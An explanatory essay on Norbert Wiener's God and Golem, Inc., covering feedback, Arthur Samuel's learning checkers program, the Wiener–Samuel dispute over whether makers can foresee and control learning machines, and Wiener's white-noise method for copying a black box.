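# Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc.: learning machines, magic and the responsibility of their makers

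## What is God and Golem, Inc., and why did Wiener write it?

Norbert Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.: A Comment on Certain Points where Cybernetics Impinges on Religion* (1964) is a short book about how building learning machines bears on religion and morals. Wiener, an American mathematician, compared the engineer who builds a machine that learns, or one that copies itself, with the God who made man in his own image and with the rabbi of Prague who, in Jewish legend, brought a clay golem to life. In much of the book, he warns about people who use such machines for base purposes, or who hope a machine will spare them from making a terrible decision.

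### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy. His father, Leo Wiener, taught Slavic languages at Harvard and schooled him largely at home. Norbert entered Tufts College at eleven, earned a Harvard doctorate at eighteen with a thesis in mathematical logic, and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919. Mathematicians know him best for his work on random processes, such as the jittering path of a particle in a fluid.

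During the Second World War, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A bomber moved at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed, so the gun had to fire at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, recounts how he and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the plane's track as a statistical series and looked for the operation on its past that would predict its future with the smallest average squared error. Conditions in the field turned out not to justify a special apparatus for predicting curved flight. But the problem involved a pilot dodging and a gunner aiming, and Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe both people in the same mathematics as the machinery.

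They concluded that pilot, gunner and machine all used feedback, which means using the results of an action to correct the next one. A household thermostat does this. If the room is colder than the set temperature, the thermostat increases the flow of fuel to the furnace, and once the room is warmer, it cuts the flow back. The heat already produced thus affects what the furnace does next, and the room stays near the set temperature without anyone having to predict how cold the night will be. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, defined feedback as controlling a machine based on its actual performance instead of its expected performance.

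In the simplest feedback loop, a motor receives an order X and multiplies any signal it receives by A, and the loop subtracts a fraction λ of the output from the order. The signal reaching the motor is then Y = X − λAY, and the output is AX / (1 + λA). If A is 100 and λ is 1, the output is about 0.99 of X. If cold grease halves the motor's strength, so that A is 50, the output drops only to about 0.98 of X. Feedback has made the result nearly independent of the load. But it can also make the machine unstable, because the denominator is zero when λA equals −1. In a real machine A depends on how fast the signal varies, and a correction that comes late enough pushes the wrong way, which amounts to a negative A. The machine then swings back and forth more and more widely.

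Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether patients ever broke down like this, and he answered at once that they did. People with an injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, may reach for a pencil, overshoot it, and keep swinging uncontrollably past it. Wiener called this a most significant confirmation that at least some voluntary movement works by feedback. A single matching illness is weak evidence for a theory of the nervous system, but it showed precisely how an arm and a gun could fail in the same way. The comparisons in *God and Golem, Inc.* are likewise about what things do, whatever they are made of.

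Along with feedback, Wiener used the notion of the message, which he defined as a sequence of measurable events spread out in time. The events may be electrical, mechanical or nervous. Thermometer readings and orders are both messages. Controlling a machine or a person means sending a message and attending to the one that comes back, so Wiener treated control as part of communication. In 1947 he chose the name "cybernetics", from the Greek word for steersman, for the whole study of communication and control in machines and living things.

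### How the book came about

*God and Golem, Inc.* was the last in a series of works by Wiener. *Cybernetics* (1948) set out the theory and its mathematics, and the second edition of 1961 added one chapter on machines that learn and reproduce and another on brain waves. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) presented the ideas to the general public as a protest against treating people as mere parts of a machine. Steve Heims, the physicist and biographer who introduced a later reissue, judged the 1954 revision more philosophical and less blunt than the first edition. A 1960 article in *Science* on the moral and technical consequences of automation added the argument that a learning machine may act too fast for its makers to understand and correct it in time.

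Wiener explained in the preface that he wrote a further book because cybernetics had grown from a programme and "a pious hope" into a working technique in engineering, biology and medicine, and unemployment caused by automation was no longer a conjecture. He had lectured several times on what these changes meant for society, ethics and religion, and he wanted to bring the lectures together. The preface gives no more personal motive, but one is easy to infer. Wiener was himself one of the makers he wrote about, since he had helped to build the wartime science of control. He had since turned against its military use, and in 1947 he refused to share his research with a missile builder.

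Wiener tried out the material in lectures at Yale in January 1962 and in a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, on the concept of information in contemporary science. Monoskop's *Le concept d'information dans la science contemporaine*, a notice of the published proceedings, lists the philosopher Gilbert Simondon and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot among those present. Wiener cites Mandelbrot's work on commodity markets with approval in the book. He then rewrote and reorganised everything, and dated the preface 30 August 1963. He died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964. The M.I.T. Press published the book that year, and it won the US National Book Award in Science, Philosophy and Religion in 1965.

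### Three subjects in eight parts

Wiener named three points at which cybernetics touches religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the coordination of machine and man. Learning bears on religion because Wiener found it hard to see how a being that cannot learn could be concerned with religion. Reproduction does because the Bible says God made man in his image, and people assume that no machine could make another machine in its own. The third subject brings in ethics, and with it the old stories about magic. Wiener regarded learning and reproduction as complementary, since an individual learns within its own life, while a species "learns" over many lives, through natural selection working on inherited variations.

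The eight parts vary greatly in length. Part I is about method. Part II is about learning machines, especially a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that came to beat him. It also covers the contests between God and the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. Parts III and IV are about reproduction. In Part III, Wiener explains what he means by a machine and by its image. In Part IV, he sketches an electrical copying method in such technical detail that he tells readers who dislike difficult material to skip it. Part V, the longest, is about sorcery, wishes that go wrong, and the use of machines in deciding on nuclear war.

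In Part VI Wiener asks which tasks should go to people and which to machines, using artificial hands, translation and medical diagnosis as examples. In Part VII he cautions about applying cybernetics to the study of society. He complains that the rules of the economic game change every ten years or so, and he calls putting precise numbers on its vague quantities "a sham and a waste of time". Part VIII is a single paragraph explaining the title. Wiener describes the machine as the modern counterpart of the Prague golem, and considers the title justified because he has treated the creative activity of God, man and machine under one heading.

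In spring 1964, the Harvard Crimson's reviewer objected that religion came second to practical problems, and compared Wiener to a mountain goat leaping from peak to peak, impressive to watch but hard to follow. Both complaints are partly right, since religion almost disappears from Part VI on and the steps between topics are often missing. But Wiener said at the outset that he was covering only one part of the subject of religion and science, and he called the book a prolegomenon, a preliminary to a full study.

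### Limited gods and limited analogies

Wiener starts by linking knowledge to communication, power to control, and the judging of human purposes to ethics and the rule-giving side of religion. Knowledge, power and worship are also facts of human life that one can study without first accepting a theology. A science of communication and control may therefore help a student of religion who does not insist on absolutes from the start.

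Wiener first rejects absolute claims about God's power and knowledge. He takes up the scoffer's question of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer seems to limit God's power. Wiener considers this more than a quibble, because infinity causes the same trouble in mathematics. Infinity divided by infinity has no fixed value. If x and y both grow without limit, x/y tends to 1 when y equals x and to 0 when y equals x squared. He concludes that "omnipotent" and "omniscient" are loose ways of asserting very great power and knowledge. They express reverence, and arguments should not treat them as exact terms.

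He then applied this to the Devil. In orthodox Jewish and Christian teaching, the Devil is one of God's creatures, since the alternative is a second, independent power of evil. In Job and *Paradise Lost*, this creature plays a game against God for human souls. Only a fool would play against an all-powerful and all-knowing opponent, yet by tradition the Devil is a master of subtlety. So if the conflict is real, God must be less than absolutely omnipotent and may lose. This led Wiener to the question he cared about, whether any creator, "even a limited one", can play a significant game with his own creature. An inventor who builds a machine to play against is such a limited creator, and in his case the answer can be looked up.

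A believer can easily escape the theological argument and keep God's omnipotence by denying that the outcome was ever in doubt. Wiener offers little in reply beyond the Devil's reputation for cleverness. The reviewer of the British edition, in a notice titled *God and Golem, Inc. by Norbert Wiener*, expected many readers to find Wiener's God only distantly connected with the God of Christian theologians, though he largely blamed the theologians for writing in language no outsider could follow. The comparison still holds for engineers, because it requires only a maker whose ability is great but finite.

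Wiener admitted that he was forcing religious situations into a cybernetic frame and doing them violence, but argued that anatomists also learn by cutting. He warned that his analogy with machines that copy themselves was not a real model of biological generation, and still less a complete model of divine creation, though it might throw some light on both.

Part I is largely addressed to the many readers in 1964 who would have refused the comparison. Wiener lists the prohibitions: one must not speak of God and man in the same breath, nor of man and the lower animals, nor of living things and machines. (He states these rules with heavy irony, as if they were his own, so a careless quotation can make him appear to hold them.) He says that whoever obeys them all may get a name as a sound thinker but will add very little to knowledge. He argues that a scientist, and an honest clergyman as well,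 has to entertain forbidden opinions experimentally and accept that they might turn out to be right. If everyone knows beforehand that the idea will fail, entertaining it is only a show of open-mindedness. He also suspected that people who claimed to be protecting holy things were often sparing themselves an unpleasant comparison. Darwin's readers had taken offence at being likened to apes, and Wiener expected a likeness to machines to offend more.

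Later, in Part IV, he goes further, calling it as dangerous to reject an analogy without proof that it leads nowhere as to assert one on too little evidence. That is doubtful as a general rule, because a bad analogy taken seriously can influence policy, which can do more harm than losing the insight from a good one. Wiener was stricter in practice. In Part VII he wants cybernetic ideas tested in engineering and biology before anyone applies them to society, and he has no patience with economists who imitate the appearance of mathematical physics without its care over measurement.

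Wiener's idea of a limited creator was easily overlooked. At the award ceremony in 1965, Jerome Wiesner, later president of MIT, spoke in place of Wiener, who had died. According to WNYC's *Roethke and Bellow Headline 1965 National Book Awards* (2017), a note on the broadcaster's archive recording, he concluded that God has nothing to fear from his creation, and so man has nothing to fear from the machine. Part II of the book suggests otherwise, since the God Wiener describes there is playing a game that he "may very well lose", and the engineer is weaker than that God.

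## How can a machine beat the person who programmed it?

Part II of *God and Golem, Inc.* rests on a real case at IBM, where Arthur Samuel wrote a program to play checkers (draughts), let it practise, and then lost to it. A program can beat its author by calculating faster and further ahead than he can, or by changing with practice until it plays in ways he never worked out. Samuel's program did both, but Wiener wrote almost entirely about the second.

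### A player that changes its own weights

Wiener defined learning in terms of messages. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and it learns if it adjusts that rule so that its results tend to improve, as measured by some criterion. A machine can meet this definition because it doesn't require life or consciousness. It does require a criterion, which is why Wiener started with games. In checkers it is always clear who has won, even when the players are very unsure how to win. He contrasts this with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, which nobody could learn to play well because the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, leaving no standard of good play.

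Some games have a clear criterion but leave nothing to learn. In ticktacktoe, people know the complete best policy, and a player who follows it will at least draw. The mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games extends this idea to harder games. Each player chooses the best move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply, that he will then make the best answer, and so on to the end of the game. This was impractical for checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices. At three choices every billionth of a second, a machine would need 10²¹ centuries.

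Wiener therefore described a machine that plays by rough judgement, as people do. It lists the legal moves and measures each one on a few features that experienced players care about, such as command (how many squares the player controls), mobility (how much choice of move the player keeps) and the number of pieces. It multiplies each measurement by a weight for the feature's importance and adds the results to get a figure of merit for the move. It then plays the move with the highest figure, which may not be the best move but allows the game to continue.

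With fixed weights, such a machine is easy to beat once you know how it plays. Wiener compares this to chess by post, where players see only each other's written moves but can still tell whether an opponent is hasty or gullible. The machine would seem rigid, and a trick that worked once would always work. To make it learn, Wiener has the machine keep a record of its games and stop playing from time to time to grade the weights instead of the moves. It raises the value of configurations that occurred mainly in games it won and lowers the value of those that occurred mainly in losses.

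In Wiener's example, a machine might give command, mobility and pieces the weights 10, 3 and 2, or else 9, 4 and 4. Even this small difference can change which move scores higher. Suppose move A measures 3 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while move B measures 2 for each. With the first weights, A scores 33 and B scores 30. With the second, A scores 31 and B scores 34.

| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Figure of merit at 10:3:2 | Figure of merit at 9:4:4 |
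|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 30 + 3 + 0 = 33 | 27 + 4 + 0 = 31 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 + 6 + 4 = 30 | 18 + 8 + 8 = 34 |

Compared with move B, move A has one more unit of command, one less of mobility and two less of pieces, so the machine plays A only when the weight on command exceeds the weight on mobility plus twice the weight on pieces. With weights of 10 for command, 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces, the comparison is 10 against 7, and the machine plays A. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, it is 9 against 12, and the machine plays B. The machine now plays a different move in the same position, although nobody has rewritten the program, and an opponent who had prepared for A faces B. Wiener wrote that the machine "will continually transform itself into a different machine", and that the history of its actual games determines which machine it becomes.

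### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel's program, which ran on an IBM 704 computer, looked ahead, a step that Wiener's sketch leaves out. It worked out its own possible moves, the possible replies, its answers to those, and so on. Counting each side's moves separately, it normally looked at least three moves ahead, and it could go as far as twenty when captures were pending. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the machine. Samuel explained that the program could not just head for the position with the highest score, because getting there would require the opponent's cooperation.

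Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead in von Neumann's way, then used a weighted score to judge the positions where the search stopped. Wiener denied that learning machines follow von Neumann's pattern. He was right about whole games, but he left out the search, which was much of what made this program hard to beat. Samuel reported that it played "a fairly interesting game" even without learning.

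Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions along with the scores that its look-ahead had given them. If it later met a stored position at the end of a three-move search, it could use a score that already contained three moves of search, in effect seeing six moves ahead. Several early attempts failed because the program lacked what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a win eventually, so the direct route scored no better than the others and the program could waste many moves. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a score's magnitude for each move of distance, which made the program hurry when it was ahead and stall when it was behind.

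With about 53,000 positions on tape, the rote learner played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not" an expert. He estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

The other method, which Samuel called generalization, is the one that resembles Wiener's description. The program scored a position by a weighted sum of 16 features from a list of 38, and it set the size and sign of the weights itself. Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same ones. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. Samuel took three black marks as a sign that Alpha's changes weren't working, and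 the program then set Alpha's leading weight to zero.

Alpha learned during play. At each turn it compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with the score its look-ahead gave now. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the machine's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. For each feature the program kept a running correlation, between −1 and 1, of how well the feature agreed with the direction of these errors. Each new case moved the correlation 1/N of the way towards 1 or −1. N rose in steps from 16 to 256, so each case counted for less as experience grew. The weights rose faster than the correlations, so a feature with three times another's correlation got eight times (2³) its weight. If a feature ranked last too often, the program moved it to a reserve list and tried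 another in its place.

This procedure is circular, because the program uses its score to correct the same score. Samuel recognized the problem but argued that even a crude score becomes more trustworthy when the program applies it several moves ahead. But a score that merely counted the squares on the board would never produce a prediction error, and it would be useless. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include the advantage in pieces, a term the program could not alter by learning. He called this term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task" and noted that if a programmer reversed its sign, the program would get better and better at give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces.

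In a first series of 28 games against Beta, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its progress was uneven, with three wins in the first seven games, then six, five and two in the next three groups of seven. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted as an advantage now counted as a drawback. Some fairly good amateurs who played the machine during the third group of games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Samuel concluded that the program learned surprisingly fast but erratically. One fault was that bad play by the opponent often misled it.

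After Samuel revised the program, Alpha played another 28 games, winning 18, losing four and drawing six. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for some of the time. Alpha's wins are evidence that the weights were improving, but they came against an earlier state of the same program, so they do not measure how well it would do against people.

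### Wiener's figures and the Nealey game

Wiener wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that Samuel's program needed 10 to 20 hours of play to surpass its programmer. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote "a day or so". Samuel's figure was 8 or 10 hours, so Wiener was close but somewhat high.

Accounts differ on how long the machine stayed ahead. According to Wiener, it beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period. Samuel, who by his own account had been no expert, then took some instruction and practice and began to win again. But Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article that reports Samuel's views at length, wrote that the program "now consistently beats him". The two accounts may describe different versions of the program. Neither writer gave scores, but both say Samuel regularly lost at some point, which is enough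 for Wiener's argument.

Wiener's description of the method is less accurate. He says the machine revises its weights after a game or a series of games, based on who won. Samuel's program revised its weights about 20 times in an average game. Wiener also says that such a machine absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent. In Samuel's test series, the opponent was the program Beta. The result is more striking than Wiener's version because the program did not have to learn its skill from a better human player.

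Wiener overestimated the program's ability. He thought that, with a little more work on the endgame, it might begin to approach master level. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes an earlier essay in which Wiener went further, saying that checkers programs already played better than a master up to the endgame. Samuel made no such claim in 1959.

A game in 1962 seemed to bear Wiener out. Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, whom IBM presented as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Many people concluded that computers had mastered checkers, but Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind the later and much stronger program Chinook, thought the game proved very little. University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his analysis. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966,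 and he had apparently made his reputation against local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was level until the sixteenth move, when Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the machine get a king without giving anything up. The program later made a bad mistake too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He believed the machine had played a perfect ending.

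In a rematch, Nealey and the program played six games by postcard, as in Wiener's comparison with chess by post. Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. Yet people believed for decades that computers had solved checkers. Schaeffer recalls that when he asked a Canadian official in 1992 why the country's research council had refused to fund his work on the game, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years earlier.

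This does not affect Wiener's main point, since he needed only a machine that could beat its maker, and Samuel was not a master. But it does show how easily people judged machines in general by one win over one person.

### The forecast about chess

Wiener was more careful about chess. In 1960 he credited chess machines with a fair amateur game, but in the book he called them "comparatively poor things" that seldom reached even that level. He explained that chess was harder because the pieces start in a cramped arrangement, and because the opening, middle game and ending call for such different policies that one set of weights cannot work for all three. He reported that friends who knew the game expected machines to reach master class in 10 to 25 years. In the 1960 article he added that he was no chess expert and would not make that prediction himself.

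His friends were about right. According to a note in an annotated copy of Wiener's article, the wait was roughly 23 years, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made a much bolder prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to Burck, he still stood by this in 1964.

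The same friends also predicted, wrongly, that human players would then lose interest in chess. Wiener had said that a game loses all interest once its complete theory is known, which is plausible for ticktacktoe. But a machine can play chess better than any person without anyone knowing the complete theory, and two people playing each other are as uncertain of the result as before.

### The game between God and his creature

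Wiener had argued that the contest between God and the Devil, in the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, is real only if God can lose. Game theory makes this argument more exact. Wiener observes that an omniscient God would already know the best way to play chess and checkers, which would make them games of von Neumann's kind. A contest with the Devil would be just as trivial, because God would know the right answer to everything the Devil might try. The contest would be no more real if God had unlimited power. If God has to put down the rebel angels with thunderbolts, Wiener says, he has only very great strength, and the battle might have ended with Satan on the throne.

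It is also hard to see how the Devil could do anything to God that God had not already determined, since God made him freely and he seems to derive all his power to act from God. Samuel's program is a small, well-documented case of a creature doing something its maker had not determined. It beat Samuel, although its rules, its list of features and its method of learning all came from him. Making an opponent therefore does not decide who will win, and a limited creator can play a significant game with his own creature.

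The example cannot show that God is a limited creator, since a believer can reply that Samuel lost because he was ignorant in ways that God is not. More modestly, it removes one common reason for thinking that a contest between a creature and its maker is impossible, which is that the creature has only what its maker gave it.

The stories fit the comparison unevenly. In Job, Satan predicts that Job will curse God if he loses what he has, and God limits what Satan may do to him, so the contest has rules and a clear test of who has won. When Job holds firm after losing his property and his children, Satan attacks his health instead, which is at least a change of policy after a defeat. But God makes the rules as well as playing, and Job, who suffers, is not a player. In *Paradise Lost* it is harder to say who wins, because Satan brings about the fall of man and God then turns it to good.

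Wiener thought that Samuel's program learned checkers in the same way, in principle, as a person does. The program could choose only among a narrow range of policies, but a person's choices are also limited, by his intelligence and imagination, and Wiener did not think the two kinds of limit were essentially different. If he was right, the practice that let Samuel regain his lead was the same kind of learning the program had done.

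### The dispute in *Science*

By the time the book appeared, Wiener and Samuel had already quarrelled in print over what the checkers program meant. In a 1960 article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits, and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. He attacked the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it. People inferred from this that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, and they stopped worrying. Wiener wrote that the checkers machines showed originality in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy, and had escaped from the completely effective control of the man who made them.

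Wiener pictured a game player's policy as a series of levels. The simplest machine chooses moves by fixed weights. A better one also changes the weights based on past games, and a better one still would decide how much of the past is relevant, since old games are of little use once the style of play has changed. Each added level takes the designer further from the choice of individual moves. Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may understand it too late to act. He compared the maker to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, someone may be able to switch a machine off but lack the information to know that he should.

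Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer set. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

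The genie is a reference to Wiener's article, which retold the story of the fisherman and the genie. He had used the image before. Vice quotes a 1949 essay in which he wrote that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Newspapers covered the dispute, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, and one headline said IBM experts had assured readers that electronic brains were no threat. Samuel's employer, IBM, sold computers and so had an interest in his argument, but the argument still needs an answer.

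Samuel's argument is a good one against anyone who thinks that a checkers program wants something, and Wiener's language of defiance and escape invited it. But the main claim of Wiener's 1960 article was about what designers can foresee and understand in time, and a machine without a will can still surprise its designer. Samuel's results are also evidence against his slogan. He had supplied the rules of checkers, a list of features, the term for pieces and a procedure for adjusting weights. In his paper's summary he stressed that the right signs and weights were "unknown and unspecified" at the start. The machine produced them, and Samuel had put them in only in the sense that he had supplied the means of finding them. The rules of arithmetic contain the answer to every sum in the same sense, but someone who knows the rules may still not know the answer.

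Samuel made a stronger case to Burck. He said that the program beat him without using any information or technique that people could not know. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This is a fair correction to Wiener, who attributed the program's success almost entirely to learning. Samuel also expected programs that would change their own rules, and then programs that would change the way they changed them, which comes close to Wiener's levels. But contrary to Wiener, he concluded that people would stay on top, because they would have to understand such things better before they could instruct a machine in them.

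That may be true of the procedure for learning, but a person can understand the procedure without understanding what it produces. Samuel knew exactly how his program adjusted its weights, yet he could not have predicted which features would become the most heavily weighted and then change sign.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an abstract for a general academic audience, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later the mathematician Pesi Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) found that paper level-headed, but wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified.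 In a covering letter to Masani, Samuel admitted how hard it had been to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

Samuel did consider one remark from an early paper by Wiener still valid. Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In a draft of his comments, Samuel was harsher on the paper and complained that people who followed its point of view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

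### Causing, foreseeing and intending

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a maker and something his machine does. The first is that he caused it, meaning it would not have happened without his work. The second is that he foresaw it, meaning he could have said beforehand that the machine would do this or something like it. The third is that he intended it, meaning he wanted it to happen, for its own sake or as a means to something else.

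Samuel caused every move his program made, but he did not foresee the particular moves or the weights behind them. He intended the program to win, and he fixed the term for pieces so that its learning would serve that end. Whether he also intended the moves depends on how loosely one uses the word. He intended the program to make whatever moves would help it win, which is presumably what Samuel meant by subsidiary intentions. This is harmless in checkers, where any legal way of winning will do. Outside games, people often state their goals badly, and a machine that follows its maker's instructions can produce a result that he caused but did not intend, and would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

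Wiener agrees that the designer and programmer have, in one sense, built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. He denies only that they must have foreseen its new habits, since otherwise Samuel should have had no difficulty beating his own program. The inference is roughly sound, but it applies equally to programs that do not learn. A program with fixed weights can also surprise its author, and beat him by searching further than he can. But its author knows how the program weighs positions, and can say that it chose A over B because he gave command a weight of 10. Samuel had to read his program's leading weights off a list that the machine printed at intervals.

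Makers of the large trained systems of 2025 and 2026 can foresee even less of what their systems will do than Samuel could. They choose the data and the criterion, and training then sets billions of weights, few of which stand for anything as recognisable as mobility or command. They discover much of what a system will do by testing it after training, including behaviour that nobody set out to produce. They have caused that behaviour, as Samuel would have insisted, but Wiener's account of the designer's position fits them better than it fitted him.

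Samuel and Wiener both held people responsible for what machines do, but for different reasons. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and its intentions are its programmer's, so any failings are human too and it makes no sense to blame the computer. Wiener argued that a maker cannot count on foreseeing what his machine will do, so he must take care over the task he gives it and remain able to understand it and stop it in time.

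In practice, Wiener asked for more than Samuel did. A programmer who meant well and made no mistakes might think he had satisfied Samuel, but he would not have satisfied Wiener, who wanted our understanding of machines to develop as fast as their performance. It is a separate question whether a maker who met Wiener's standard and still failed to foresee some harm would have an excuse.

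## Can a machine make another machine in its own image?

Wiener answered yes, provided that a machine counts as an image of another when it does what the original does. In Parts III and IV, he described a way for one electrical machine to pass its behaviour to another. He offered this as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by working out one way to do it. He did not claim that it was the only way, and he was certain that living things do not use it.

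### Images that look alike and images that work alike

Wiener distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like its original, from an operative image, which does what its original does. In Greek legend, Pygmalion carved a statue, Galatea, in the likeness of his ideal woman. The statue was at first only a pictorial image, but it became an operative one when the gods brought it to life. A lathe that copies gunstocks reproduces only their shape, and the copy works as a gunstock because its function is so simple. A printed circuit is a better example of a picture that becomes an operative image. The press prints a picture of the circuit in metallic ink, and the picture then carries current as the circuit would. An operative image need not look like its original, and Wiener thought that being able to replace the original in its action was "a much deeper similarity" than looking like it.

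Wiener wanted to compare machines by what they do, so he needed a definition that ignored what they are made of. He defined a machine as a device that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, instead of using the everyday idea of a machine as a source of power. The output at any moment depends on the input up to that moment. Engineers call such a device a transducer, and amplifiers and thermostats are examples. One machine is a perfect operative image of another if it gives the same output for every possible input. Nobody can check this by trying every input, because there are infinitely many.

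### Why noise is enough

Linear machines avoid this problem. A machine is linear if the sum of two inputs always produces the sum of their separate outputs. A steady wave fed into a linear circuit comes out as a wave of the same frequency, changed only in size and timing. Any input is a sum of such waves, so an engineer who has measured the response to each frequency can work out the response to any input.

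This fails for a machine that squares its input. If the input is a + b, the output is a² + b² + 2ab, and 2ab does not appear when the engineer tests a and b separately. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener compared attempts to extend linear methods to such machines with the last days of Ptolemaic astronomy, when astronomers added correction after correction until the system collapsed.

Wiener proposed testing a machine with random noise. The electrons in an electric current arrive irregularly, and an amplifier can turn this irregularity into a hiss. Wiener called this the shot effect, and engineers now usually call it white noise. Given enough time, the noise will come close to any possible input, so a single kind of test covers every case. Noise also carries no message, so any pattern in the output must come from the machine. Wiener concluded that the statistics of a machine's response to noise are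 an operative image of it, in the form of a message from which someone could build an equivalent machine. This reminded him of the joke that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg. He also thought it conceivable, though far beyond anyone's ability, to send a human being by telegraph.

Wiener had held the idea for about twenty years. *Cybernetic Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2023), a mathematical reconstruction of the method, reprints a recollection by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. In the winter of 1943–44, a group of scientists was discussing how to examine an unknown enemy device, and Wiener suggested feeding it white noise. According to McCulloch, John von Neumann knew this would not work, because a test signal has to match what the device is built to pick out.

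That is a serious practical objection. A box might do nothing until it receives one particular sequence of fifty digits. Noise will eventually produce that sequence, but the box will look exactly like one that does nothing for longer than any experiment could last. Wiener's argument shows that noise is sufficient in the long run, but doesn't guarantee that it is sufficient in a test of reasonable length.

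### From the black box to the white box

Wiener called a machine with unknown workings a black box, and a machine built to a known plan a white box. The experimenter feeds the same random noise into the black box and a white box, multiplies their outputs from moment to moment, and averages the product. The average is large if the outputs tend to rise and fall together, but positive and negative products cancel if they are unrelated. This average is the white box's coefficient, the amount of that white box in the black box. To copy the black box, the experimenter repeats this for a whole set of white boxes, turns each one up or down to match its coefficient, and adds their outputs together.

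A small example shows that this works exactly. Suppose the noise x has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x and x³ both average 0, x² averages 1, and x⁴ averages 3. The black box has no memory and outputs 2x + 3(x² − 1), but the experimenter does not know this. He has two white boxes, which output x and (x² − 1)/√2.

Multiplying the black box's output by x gives 2x² + 3(x³ − x), which averages 2. Multiplying it by (x² − 1)/√2 gives

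2(x³ − x)/√2 + 3(x² − 1)²/√2.

The part with x³ − x averages 0. Since (x² − 1)² equals x⁴ − 2x² + 1, it averages 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the whole expression averages 6/√2, which is 3√2 or about 4.24. With the white boxes set to these values, the copy puts out

2 · x + 3√2 · (x² − 1)/√2 = 2x + 3(x² − 1).

The experimenter has rebuilt the black box without looking inside it.

The sum came out right because the two white boxes are orthogonal, which means that the product of their outputs averages zero when both receive the same noise. Each average therefore measures only one component. White boxes that put out x and x³ would not be orthogonal, because their product, x⁴, averages 3. With them, a black box that only cubed its input would seem to contain three units of x. Replacing x³ with x³ − 3x fixes this, since x(x³ − 3x) averages 3 − 3 = 0. The expressions x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x belong to a series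 called the Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian noise.

Wiener also required the white boxes to be normal, meaning that the square of each one's output averages 1. This is why the example divides x² − 1 by √2. They must also be closed, meaning that sums of them can approximate any machine of the kind in question to any desired accuracy.

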